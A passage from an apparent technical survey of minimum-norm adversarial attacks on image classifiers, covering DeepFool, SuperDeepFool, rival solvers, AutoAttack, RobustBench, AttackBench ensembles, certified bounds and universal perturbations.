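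A perturbation can have both properties and still be longer than the minimum. The point (1, −1) is also on the boundary, and the straight line to it from the image meets the boundary at a right angle. It is closer to the image than the boundary points on either side of it, but it is 2.236 away, more than five times the true minimum distance. If the boundary is smooth, a perturbation that lacks either property must be too long.

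### Both tests on CIFAR-10

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran DeepFool on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers. They multiplied each perturbation by a factor γ below 1 and counted how many shortened perturbations still fooled the network. The success rate dropped sharply only when γ was close to 0.9, whereas shortening minimal perturbations even slightly would have restored the original labels. Many perturbations were therefore about a tenth too long for their own direction. DeepFool's deliberate 2% overshoot accounts for little of this. As in the example, the likely cause is that the search stops at the first misclassified image it reaches, which may lie well past the boundary.

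The directions were worse. The table gives the cosine between the perturbation and the gradient at its end for three CIFAR-10 networks.

| Network | DeepFool | SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| Wide ResNet 28-10 | 0.21 | 0.80 |

On LeNet, a small early network, DeepFool's direction is nearly right. On the ResNet-18, a cosine of 0.14 corresponds to an angle of 82 degrees, so the perturbation runs nearly parallel to the boundary. The direction is still far from random, since two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

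SuperDeepFool's cosine of 0.72 is a large improvement, but it corresponds to an angle of 44 degrees, so by this test its perturbations are not minimal either.

### An extra projection

The correction uses information that DeepFool ignores. When DeepFool reaches a misclassified image x̃, it has found a place near the boundary, and the gradient there shows which way the boundary faces. SuperDeepFool computes w at x̃, as the gradient of the new label's score minus that of the original label's score. It then discards the part of the perturbation that does not point along w:

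x ← x₀ + ((x̃ − x₀)·w / ‖w‖₂²) · w

The algorithm draws a flat surface through x̃ at right angles to w and moves to the point on this surface nearest to the original image x₀. If the boundary were flat there, this point would be the minimum.

The new perturbation is as long as the old one multiplied by cos θ, so a projection can only shorten it. This has a drawback: the image may fall back into the region of its original label. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that repeated projections, with nothing else in between, either line the perturbation up with the gradient or shrink it to zero. SuperDeepFool therefore alternates between the two operations:

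1. Run DeepFool from the current image until the label changes.
2. Project once, as above.
3. If the image has returned to its original label, go back to step 1. Otherwise stop.

A line search at the end then shortens the perturbation, without turning it, until it only just changes the label.

In the example, the gradient at (0.2, 1.4) is (−1, −2.8). Projecting the perturbation onto the direction of this gradient changes it from (0.2, 0.4) to (0.149, 0.418). The image is still misclassified, so the loop ends.

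| Perturbation | Components | Length |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | (0.200, 0.400) | 0.447 |
| DeepFool after a line search | (0.175, 0.351) | 0.392 |
| After the projection | (0.149, 0.418) | 0.444 |
| After the projection and a line search | (0.131, 0.367) | 0.390 |
| True minimum | (0.134, 0.366) | 0.390 |

The earlier curved example, with the lead a² + b − 0.5, shows why the loop is needed. DeepFool reached the boundary at a distance of 0.408, while the minimum was 0.394. The first projection takes the image back to "cat", and DeepFool then reaches the boundary again at 0.398. Another round reduces the distance to 0.395.

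How often to project has to be found by experiment. On a small CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's median perturbation was 0.15 long and took 14 gradient computations. One projection after every DeepFool step reduced the median to 0.13, and three projections after every step gave 0.14. Running DeepFool until the image was misclassified before each projection gave the best result, 0.10, and took 32 gradient computations. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues speculate that frequent projections undo DeepFool's progress towards the boundary. They have not proved that the combined algorithm converges.

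### Overshoot and direction

In the worked example, a line search alone cuts DeepFool's perturbation from 0.447 to 0.392. This removes about 96% of the excess, so almost all of the error in this example is overshoot. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues made the same comparison on an ordinary Wide ResNet and three robust networks, all trained on CIFAR-10. The last column below shows the share of DeepFool's excess that the line search removes, with SuperDeepFool's result taken as the minimum.

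| Network | DeepFool | DeepFool after a line search | SuperDeepFool after a line search | Share due to overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 30% |
| Robust 1 | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 52% |
| Robust 2 | 1.73 | 1.40 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Robust 3 | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.04 | 72% |

The line search shortened DeepFool's perturbations by 15% to 19% on every network. The remaining error is in direction, and it varies much more between networks. On the ordinary network, the shortened perturbation is still almost 80% longer than SuperDeepFool's, while on the third robust network it is only 9% longer. SuperDeepFool may also miss the minimum, so the directional error is probably larger than these figures suggest. A tester who uses DeepFool can easily remove the overshoot, because a line search needs only the network's labels, but correcting the direction takes a different search.

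### Five other solvers

Other researchers had already built attacks that find smaller perturbations than DeepFool. The five below all use gradients and differ mainly in how they keep the perturbation small while searching for a misclassification.

**Carlini–Wagner.** Carlini and Wagner turn the two goals into one sum. Let g(x′) be the score of the original label minus the highest other score, so that g is negative when the image is misclassified. The untargeted attack then solves

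minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max(g(x′), 0)

They write each pixel value as ½(tanh(v) + 1) and let the optimiser adjust v, which keeps the pixel between 0 and 1. The weight c is hard to choose. In the worked example, c = 0.2 leaves the image at (0.1, 1.25), where it still has its original label, and the attack succeeds only once c reaches 0.268. If c is far too large, the first steps move towards a wrong label with little regard for the size of the change, and can end at a distant part of the boundary. The attack therefore searches for the smallest c that works, running up to 10,000 steps for each value it tries.

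**DDN.** The right weight varies enormously from image to image. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found values from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ on MNIST. Their own attack, DDN, has no weight at all. In each round it takes a step along the gradient of the training loss and then rescales the whole perturbation δ to a set length ε:

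x′ = x + ε · δ / ‖δ‖₂

If the image was misclassified before the step, ε shrinks by 5%, and otherwise it grows by 5%. The image moves back and forth across the boundary while the gradient turns the perturbation towards a better direction. The attack returns the shortest perturbation that succeeded. On MNIST, DDN came within 5% of the Carlini–Wagner distance using 100 gradients, while the Carlini–Wagner attack had used about 54,000.

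**FMN.** DDN works only for ℓ2. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. Their attack, FMN, treats ε as a limit, so it shortens a perturbation that exceeds ε but does not stretch one that falls short. Until it finds a first misclassified image, it sets the limit with the same linear estimate that DeepFool uses:

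ε = ‖δ‖ₚ + g(x′) / ‖∇g(x′)‖_q

In the worked example, the first limit would be 0.447, the length of DeepFool's step. After the first success, FMN adjusts ε by a small percentage that shrinks over time, so the oscillation around the boundary decreases.

**FAB.** Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, stayed closest to DeepFool. Their attack, FAB, linearises the boundary at the current image xᵢ, as DeepFool does. To keep the search near the original image x₀, it projects both xᵢ and x₀ onto the resulting flat surface and mixes the two projections:

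xᵢ₊₁ = (1 − α) · proj(xᵢ) + α · proj(x₀)

The weight α is at most 0.1 in their MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests, and it shrinks when xᵢ is already close to the boundary. FAB also lengthens each step slightly so that it crosses the boundary. Whenever it finds a misclassified image, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues from there. Its projections satisfy the pixel limits exactly, whereas DeepFool users clip the image afterwards. Croce and Hein added these changes to DeepFool one at a time on a robust MNIST network, and each one made the attack stronger.

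**ALMA.** Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, returned to a weighted sum but let the attack tune the weight as it runs. ALMA minimises

D(x′, x) + P(d, ρ, μ)

where D is the chosen distance and d is a rescaled version of g. The penalty P rises with d, and μ is its slope at the boundary. While the image keeps its original label, μ increases, and after a success it decreases. If the attack makes no progress, it also raises ρ, which makes the penalty steeper. In the theory behind the method, μ approaches the exact weight that the problem requires, such as the 0.268 in the worked example. In practice μ jumps about, so ALMA averages it over many steps. For one MNIST digit, averaging cut the final perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71. The method works for any distance with usable gradients, including measures of perceived colour difference.

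### Distances and costs compared

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared all these attacks on an ordinary Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 and on two ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet, one ordinary and one adversarially trained under ℓ2. Each cell gives the median ℓ2 length of the perturbation and the average number of gradient computations per image.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, robust |
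|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26, 14 | 0.31, 23 | 1.36, 34 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.12, 90,000 | 0.21, 82,667 | 1.17, 52,000 |
| DDN | 0.13, 100 | 0.17, 1,000 | 1.10, 1,000 |
| FMN | 0.11, 100 | 0.10, 1,000 | 0.82, 1,000 |
| FAB | 0.11, 100 | 0.10, 900 | 0.81, 900 |
| ALMA | 0.10, 100 | 0.10, 100 | 0.85, 100 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09, 25 | 0.09, 37 | 0.80, 49 |

DeepFool's median distance is about three times SuperDeepFool's on the two ordinary networks and 1.7 times on the robust one. SuperDeepFool's distances differ only slightly from those of its best rivals, so its main advantage over them is speed. It took 0.48 seconds in the CIFAR-10 test, while the other modern attacks took between 1.4 and 2.3 seconds and Carlini–Wagner took 735. FMN, FAB, ALMA and SuperDeepFool search in different ways but find nearly the same distances, which suggests that the true minimum is not much smaller. This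 is not proof, though, and Pintor and colleagues warn that many attacks share the same assumptions and tend to fail together.

SuperDeepFool does not always find the smallest perturbation. On a very robust MNIST network, ALMA's median perturbation was 1.26 after 1,000 gradient computations, while SuperDeepFool's was 1.37 after 52. DeepFool had a median of 5.31, more than four times ALMA's, and failed on 6.6% of the images. Carlini–Wagner, which required the most computation of the attacks tested, fooled the network on fewer than 5% of the images.

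Measurements of DeepFool's error also differ between papers. Carlini and Wagner wrote their own version of DeepFool and reported average distances of 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on ImageNet, against 0.17 and 0.32 for their attack. Two years later, in the DDN tests, Rony and colleagues used the version in the Foolbox software library on networks of the same designs. DeepFool then averaged 0.18 and 0.38, and Carlini–Wagner averaged 0.15 and 0.47. DeepFool had the smallest median of the three attacks on ImageNet, 0.27, although it failed on 1.5% of the images. The test put DDN at a disadvantage, since DDN rounded its images to 256 brightness levels at every step. Still, the nearly fivefold difference between the two measurements of DeepFool on the same CIFAR-10 design probably comes from the code or its settings. The threefold error on modern networks calls for similar caution, because the designers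 of a competing attack measured it using one implementation on particular networks.

Because SuperDeepFool is fast, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues could also use it for adversarial training. They fine-tuned a Wide ResNet on adversarial CIFAR-10 images made with SuperDeepFool and compared it with a network trained on DDN images. Their network was slightly more accurate on clean images (90.8% against 89.0%), and its median distance to the boundary, measured with SuperDeepFool, was larger (1.01 against 0.73). They also tested both networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at four ℓ2 budgets between 0.3 and 0.6. Their network's robust accuracy was 0.6 to 6.7 percentage points higher, depending on the budget.

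### Reading DeepFool's original figures

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that DeepFool might miss the smallest perturbation, but they believed its results were good approximations. Their figures are upper bounds, so later results can only lower them, which strengthens the main finding that a tiny change can fool an accurate network. GoogLeNet's ρ was already only 0.0019, and if DeepFool overestimated it by the same factor as on the ordinary ResNet-50, the true value would be below 0.0006. The error may have been smaller on the simplest networks of 2015, because DeepFool's direction fits LeNet well.

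The DDN tests show that comparisons between networks are less reliable. Rony and colleagues attacked two robust MNIST networks, one that Mądry and colleagues trained under ℓ∞ and one trained on DDN images, and recorded the smallest perturbation that any of three attacks found.

| MNIST network | Median, DeepFool | Median, best of three attacks | Accuracy at ℓ2 budget 1.5, DeepFool | Accuracy at ℓ2 budget 1.5, best of three |
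|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 5.29 | 1.83 | 93.1% | 67.3% |
| Trained on DDN images | 4.18 | 2.55 | 92.7% | 87.2% |

Mądry and colleagues' network ranks first under DeepFool but clearly second under the stronger test. A likely reason is gradient masking. According to earlier work cited by Croce and Hein, MNIST networks trained under ℓ∞ look misleadingly robust when gradient attacks measure them under ℓ2. In Croce and Hein's own ℓ2 tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, DeepFool's estimate of a network's robust accuracy was, at worst, 91.4 percentage points higher than the best attack's.

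DeepFool can also exaggerate the effect of a small change in a network's design. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Max-pooling raised the median distance from 0.40 to 0.90 (125%) when measured with DeepFool, but only from 0.16 to 0.21 (about 31%) when measured with SuperDeepFool. The network became more robust by both measures, but most of the increase measured with DeepFool came from the attack's larger error on the network with max-pooling.

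## Measuring defended networks with ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

Researchers usually compare defended networks by their robust accuracy at one perturbation size, such as an ℓ∞ change of 8/255. This ranking can mislead even when the measured distances are accurate, because the network that leads at that size may trail at another. Minimum-norm attacks avoid this problem because their distances give the robust accuracy at every size.

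### Robust accuracy as a curve

Let d(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes a network misclassify image x, or zero if the network already gets x wrong. The robustness–perturbation curve gives, for each size ε, the share of the N test images whose distance is greater than ε:

ρ(ε) = (number of images with d(x) > ε) / N

Suppose a tester measures network P on five images and finds distances of 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. P misclassifies the first image without any attack, so its curve starts at a clean accuracy of 80%. The curve drops to 60% at ε = 0.4, 40% at 0.6, 20% at 0.7 and zero at 0.9. On the same images, network Q has distances of 0, 0.2, 0.3, 1.1 and 1.4.

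| Perturbation size ε | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 0% | 40% |

P appears more robust than Q when tested at 0.5, but less robust at 0.75. The area under each curve is the average distance, because each image adds a strip one fifth high and as wide as its distance. This area is 0.52 for P and 0.60 for Q, so Q is more robust on average.

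Scionis and colleagues found such a crossing between two CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ2. At the standard perturbation size of 0.5, a network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations classified 70.3% of attacked images correctly, compared with 58.9% for a network trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together. At larger sizes, the second network was more accurate.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The usual tool for measuring robust accuracy at a single size is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled in 2020. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four attacks and attributes its popularity to their variety, their fixed settings and their automatic convergence checks:

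- APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, applied to the ordinary training loss.
- A targeted APGD, which uses a loss based on differences between class scores.
- A targeted version of FAB.
- Square, a black-box attack that tries random square-shaped changes and needs no gradients.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. Square is included partly to expose gradient masking, since it can succeed where gradients are useless. If the other attacks succeed on no images that APGD fails on, that is mild evidence against masking. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports this outcome for a small CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-18 with a robust accuracy of 50.45% at 8/255.

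RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies AutoAttack to more than 120 networks and offers over 80 of them for download. When its organisers began, the literature contained more than 3,000 papers, but it was unclear which defences worked. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, reports that a large study with AutoAttack had improved on almost all the original evaluations, so most defences were weaker than their designers had reported.

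A fixed test also encourages defences that resist only that test. The RobustBench leaderboard therefore accepts results from adaptive attacks, each designed for one defence, to show the best known robust accuracy for each network. Adaptive attacks take a lot of work and cannot be standardised, so the leaderboard relies mainly on AutoAttack.

### How close one attack comes to the best of many

AutoAttack's result doesn't show whether another attack would have found smaller perturbations. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of gradient attacks on the same networks. For each image they kept the smallest perturbation any attack found, and scored every attack by its distance from this combined result.

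The score, which they call optimality, uses the area under the robustness–perturbation curve. Let L be the size at which the combined result brings the robust accuracy to zero, and let c be the clean accuracy. An attack that finds nothing up to L leaves the accuracy at c throughout, so the area under its curve is c · L. The score is the share of the possible reduction in area that an attack achieves:

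optimality = (c · L − area for the attack) / (c · L − area for the combined result)

Suppose two attacks on network P together find the distances given above:

| Image | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Here L is 0.9 and c is 0.8, so c · L is 0.72, and the combined result has an area of 0.52. Attack 1 has an area of 0.56, because its distance of 1.2 counts only up to 0.9. Its optimality is 0.16 / 0.20, or 80%. Attack 2 has an area of 0.58 and an optimality of 70%. Running both attacks and keeping the better answer for each image gives 100%.

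AttackBench allowed each attack up to 2,000 queries per image, counting each forward or backward pass through the network as one query. It also included fixed-budget attacks, using a search that doubles or halves ε and then narrows the range. The best scores on CIFAR-10 were 98.4% for σ-zero under ℓ0, 93.2% for PDPGD under ℓ1, 92.9% for DDN under ℓ2 and 97.6% for targeted APGD under ℓ∞.

DeepFool was among the five worst attacks on CIFAR-10 under both norms it supports. The version in the Foolbox library scored 40.6% under ℓ2 and 46.8% under ℓ∞, and the version in the ART library scored 32.3% under ℓ2. A simple one-step gradient attack scored 37.9% under ℓ2. The ℓ2 scores for the individual networks show where DeepFool fails:

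| CIFAR-10 network | DeepFool | DDN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.2% | 98.0% |
| Certified defence | 57.6% | 88.7% |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 27.1% | 97.9% |
| Gradient masking | 0.9% | 83.2% |
| Adversarial training with augmented data | 50.0% | 96.6% |

On the network with gradient masking, DeepFool fooled the classifier on every image, but its perturbations were so large that they were almost useless for measurement. FAB, which uses the same linear estimate of the boundary, fell from 96.8% on the ordinary network to 1.4% on this one. Both attacks calculate step length from the gradient's size, which is unreliable on such a network. Cinà and colleagues observe that nearly all the top attacks choose step length independently of the gradient's size.

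The ranking ignores speed. On the ordinary network, DeepFool used only about 160 of its 2,000 queries. The pool also didn't include SuperDeepFool.

AttackBench confirmed that an attack's performance depends heavily on its implementation. Under ℓ1, APGD scored 90.9% in its original version and about 26% in ART. The ART version restarts the attack five times by default, which used up the queries before the search could reach smaller perturbations. Another library's version of DeepFool crashed on some batches of images.

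### Building an ensemble within a query limit

No attack in AttackBench matched the combined result, so a tester should run several. Running every attack at full length takes a lot of computation, and many would find the same perturbations. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published a method for choosing which attacks to run and how many queries to give each one.

Their pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks. Three of them, FMN, ALMA and DDN, are the solvers from the previous section. PDPGD and PDGD adjust the perturbation and the weight on misclassification together, and σ-zero is designed to change few pixels. The seventh, APGDmin, is a new minimum-norm version of APGD that sets and adjusts its limit on the perturbation much as FMN does.

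The researchers also ran variants of these attacks. Some aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn, and others started from one of five random points. Each run could use up to 1,000 queries, and they recorded its best distance every ten queries. They could then calculate, without attacking the networks again, how any mixture of shorter runs would have performed.

A greedy algorithm divides the queries:

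1. Start with no queries for any attack.
2. For every attack, consider raising its allowance to each higher multiple of 100, up to 1,000.
3. Calculate how much each increase would raise the average optimality, and divide this gain by the number of added queries.
4. Make the increase with the highest gain per query.
5. Repeat until the total is used up or no increase helps.

Suppose 200 queries for one attack would bring the average optimality to 60%, while 1,000 queries for another would bring it to 90%. The gains are 0.3 and 0.09 percentage points per query, so the algorithm starts with the first attack. It then recalculates the other gains with that attack in place, so an attack that would only duplicate its results no longer offers a gain. The algorithm never takes back queries it has assigned, so it may miss the best way to divide them.

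Scionis and colleagues applied the method to 30 robust networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet, with 1,000 test images each. They used 17 networks to divide the queries and held out the other 13, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, to test the result. For each norm they built ensembles with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, and each larger ensemble extends the smaller one. The largest ensembles had these members:

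| Norm | Queries per attack | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 8,500, PDPGD 3,200, FMN 300 | none |
| ℓ1 | APGDmin 9,000, PDPGD 2,700, FMN 300 | ALMA |
| ℓ2 | PDGD 6,100, ALMA 3,000, APGDmin 2,900 | DDN, FMN, PDPGD |
| ℓ∞ | APGDmin 7,500, PDPGD 3,500, FMN 1,000 | none |

DDN had the highest ℓ2 score in AttackBench but is not in the ℓ2 ensemble, presumably because it finds few perturbations that the other attacks miss.

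### The ensembles against AutoAttack

Average optimality on the held-out networks stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the average on the 17 networks used for the design, so the division of queries carries over to new networks. Scionis and colleagues then compared the largest ensembles with AutoAttack, both on whole curves and on robust accuracy at the standard sizes. To draw AutoAttack's curves, they ran it at ten sizes per network and joined the results with straight lines. The standard sizes for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ are 12, 0.5 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 40, 3 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

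| Norm | Networks where the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack, whole curve | The same, at the standard size | Ensemble's average robust accuracy at the standard size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. The ensemble's largest advantage at a standard perturbation size was on an ImageNet network under ℓ2, where AutoAttack left 20.3% of images correctly classified and the ensemble left 15.5%. Under ℓ∞, the norm that most defences and leaderboards use, AutoAttack remained slightly stronger at the standard size. There is no AutoAttack result to compare for ℓ0, but the ensemble reached at least 98.1% optimality on every held-out network.

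The comparison of whole curves favours the ensembles, because it measures both methods against the best result of the pool from which the ensembles come. The comparison at the standard sizes lacks this bias and instead favours AutoAttack, which attacks at exactly those sizes. AutoAttack skips images on which one of its attacks has already succeeded, so it used only about 200 queries per image on the weakest held-out networks and about 7,000 on the strongest. The 12,000-query ensembles use more queries than AutoAttack does for one size, but they produce the whole curve. Under ℓ2, even the 4,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack at the standard size on all 13 networks.

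A tester can also stop early, because more queries can only lower a network's measured curve. If a new network's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an older network's curve after 12,000, the remaining 8,000 queries cannot bring it above the older one's.

### Rankings that depend on the size and the norm

Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank the networks at ten perturbation sizes. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two. Some movement is unsurprising, because the ranking mostly reflects clean accuracy at very small sizes and depends at very large ones on the few images on which the attack still fails. Networks with nearly equal scores can also swap places because of a handful of images. But a move of five places in a list of 20 is large enough to change which defence a leaderboard reader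 would choose.

To rank networks without picking a size, Scionis and colleagues compare each one with an imaginary best defence. For each image, this defence has the largest distance that any tested network achieved. A network's Defense Optimality Index is the area under its curve divided by the area under the imaginary defence's curve. For networks P and Q, the largest distances are 0, 0.4, 0.6, 1.1 and 1.4, with an average of 0.70. P therefore scores 0.52 / 0.70, or 74%, and Q scores 86%. The index does not show that P is better at small sizes, so the researchers advise users to look at the part of the curve that matters for their purpose.

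The choice of norm matters even more. Two of the CIFAR-10 networks are ResNet-18s from the same paper, one trained under ℓ∞ and the other under ℓ2. At the standard ℓ∞ size, the ℓ∞-trained network has a robust accuracy of 57.4% and the ℓ2-trained network 44.0%. At the standard ℓ1 size, the ℓ∞-trained network falls to 4.4%, while the ℓ2-trained network stays at 43.6%. The CIFAR-10 network with the highest index under ℓ∞ ranks 13th under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2.

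### Attack results and certified bounds

The smallest perturbation found by a pool of attacks may still be larger than the true minimum. An optimality of 100% means only that no attack in the pool did better, and adding a new attack can lower the scores of all the older ones. All the attacks in the 2026 pool rely on gradients, so Scionis and colleagues warn that the pool cannot faithfully evaluate defences that mask their gradients or contain steps without usable gradients.

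An attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and a certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no smaller perturbation can fool the network. Suppose a certificate for network P guarantees distances of at least 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 for the five images. At ε = 0.45, attacks leave three images correctly classified, and the certificate guarantees that two of them are robust. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 40% and 60%. Better attacks or proofs could narrow this range.

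The linear regions of a ReLU network provide one kind of certificate, as in the work of Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein. Randomised smoothing provides another, for ℓ2, and works for large networks. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has a probability p above one half, no perturbation shorter than

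σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, the guaranteed distance is 0.32 for p = 0.9 and 0.58 for p = 0.99. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier and not to the original network. It also has a small chance of being wrong, because the user estimates p from a limited number of noisy copies. More noise can extend the guarantee, but it makes the pictures harder to classify.

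RobustBench accepts networks with certificates but concentrates on attack results, so its robust accuracies are upper bounds.

### The highest robust accuracies

When Bunzel catalogued the leaderboard in July 2026, its newest network was from 2024. The method in *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) set the records in all three of these tests.

| Test | Robust accuracy | Previous record | Clean accuracy |
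|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ size 8/255 | 75.28% | 73.71% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 size 0.5 | 87.28% | 84.97% | 95.51% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ size 4/255 | 62.12% | 59.56% | 78.80% |

The ImageNet test allows each colour value to change only half as much as the ℓ∞ test for CIFAR-10, yet the best network still fails on nearly 38% of the images. The records are also far above the average robust accuracy in Bunzel's catalogue, which is 53.44% for the 98 CIFAR-10 networks tested under ℓ∞ and 46.69% for the 30 ImageNet networks.

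MeanSparse modifies a network after adversarial training. Just before each activation function, it replaces any value close to its channel's average with the average itself. Amini and colleagues reason that small variations around the average carry little information about the class but give an attacker something to exploit. To decide how close a value must be to be replaced, they tried several thresholds and kept the one that gave the highest robust accuracy without hurting clean accuracy.

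Inside that band the output is constant, so its gradient is zero. Three of AutoAttack's four attacks use gradients and could miss useful directions there, so some of the gain of 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points may come from gradient masking. An adaptive attack that replaces the flat band with a smooth slope when computing gradients would test this.

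## Why boundaries lie so close: universal perturbations and features people do not use

Minimum-norm attacks measure how far an image is from the nearest decision boundary, but not whether the boundaries around different images have anything in common or why training leaves them so close. In 2016 researchers built a single perturbation that changes the labels a network gives most photographs, which revealed a common pattern in where the boundaries lie. In 2019 another group trained networks on pictures that look mislabelled to people, which suggested why training puts the boundaries there.

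### One perturbation for most images

DeepFool computes a new perturbation for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one perturbation v that works on most images:

‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ and k(x + v) ≠ k(x) for at least a share 1 − δ of images

They built it up from DeepFool steps:

1. Start with v = 0 and a set of training images.
2. Add v to the next image. If the label changes, move on.
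3. If the label stays the same, run DeepFool from the altered image and add the resulting step to v.
4. If v now exceeds the size limit ξ, shorten it under ℓ2, or cap each value under ℓ∞.
5. Go through the images again until v changes the labels of the required share.

Suppose three two-pixel images have flat boundaries, and v₁ and v₂ are the changes to the two pixels.

| Image | Its label changes when | DeepFool step | v after the step |
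|---|---|---|---|
| A | v₁ reaches 0.3 | (0.3, 0) | (0.3, 0) |
| B | 0.6v₁ + 0.8v₂ reaches 0.4 | (0.132, 0.176) | (0.432, 0.176) |
| C | v₂ reaches 0.3 | (0, 0.124) | (0.432, 0.3) |

The final v has length 0.53 and moves all three images to or past their boundaries. It would not fool a fourth image whose label changes only when v₁ is −0.3 or lower. A short universal perturbation can exist only if many images have boundaries in similar directions.

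Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed their perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet training photographs, ten per class on average, and tested them on 50,000 others. Under ℓ∞, they let each colour value change by at most 10 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, which is hard to see in most photographs. The table gives the fooling rate, the share of test images whose predicted label changed.

| Network used to make v | Fooling rate on that network | Fooling rates on the other five |
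|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |

The perturbations transfer to every other network tested, and especially well between VGG-16 and VGG-19, which have closely related designs. They are far from minimal, since the limit of 10 steps (10/255) is two and a half times the standard ImageNet test size of 4/255.

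Finding a universal perturbation also takes few training images. With 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, the algorithm found a perturbation that changed GoogLeNet's labels for more than 30% of test images. Reordering the training images gave different perturbations, and the cosine between any two of them was at most 0.1. GoogLeNet put most of the altered images into a few "dominant" classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect that these classes occupy large regions of image space.

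Training on universal perturbations helped only a little. The researchers made ten perturbations for VGG-F and fine-tuned the network for five passes over the training images, adding one of the ten to each of about half the images. A new universal perturbation then fooled the network on 76.2% of test images, down from 93.7%. After a second round of the same procedure, the rate was 80.0%.

### Directions that images share

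Random noise changes far fewer labels than a universal perturbation of the same size. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a universal perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 7.8, about 4% of the length of an average photograph, changed 85% of CaffeNet's labels. Random noise of the same length changed 10%.

In an image with n values, random changes mostly cancel, and only about 1/√n of their length points straight at the boundary. For an ImageNet photograph, that fraction is 1/388, so random noise has to be about 388d long to reach a flat boundary at distance d. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put the necessary length at about 78 for most photographs, which implies that the nearest boundary is about 0.2 away.

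A universal perturbation is a tenth as long as the random noise needed to fool the network. The shortest perturbations that carry different images across the decision boundary must therefore point in related directions. If the directions were unrelated, a universal perturbation would have to be about as long as the noise.

To examine this relation, the researchers ran DeepFool on many photographs, scaled each perturbation to length 1 and used the results as the columns of a matrix. The shortest path to the boundary is perpendicular to it, so each column should be a normal, an arrow showing which way the boundary faces near that photograph. The singular values of the matrix measure how strongly the arrows concentrate along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Ten arrows pointing the same way would give a first singular value of √10 and nine zeros, while ten arrows perpendicular to one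 another would give ten values of 1.

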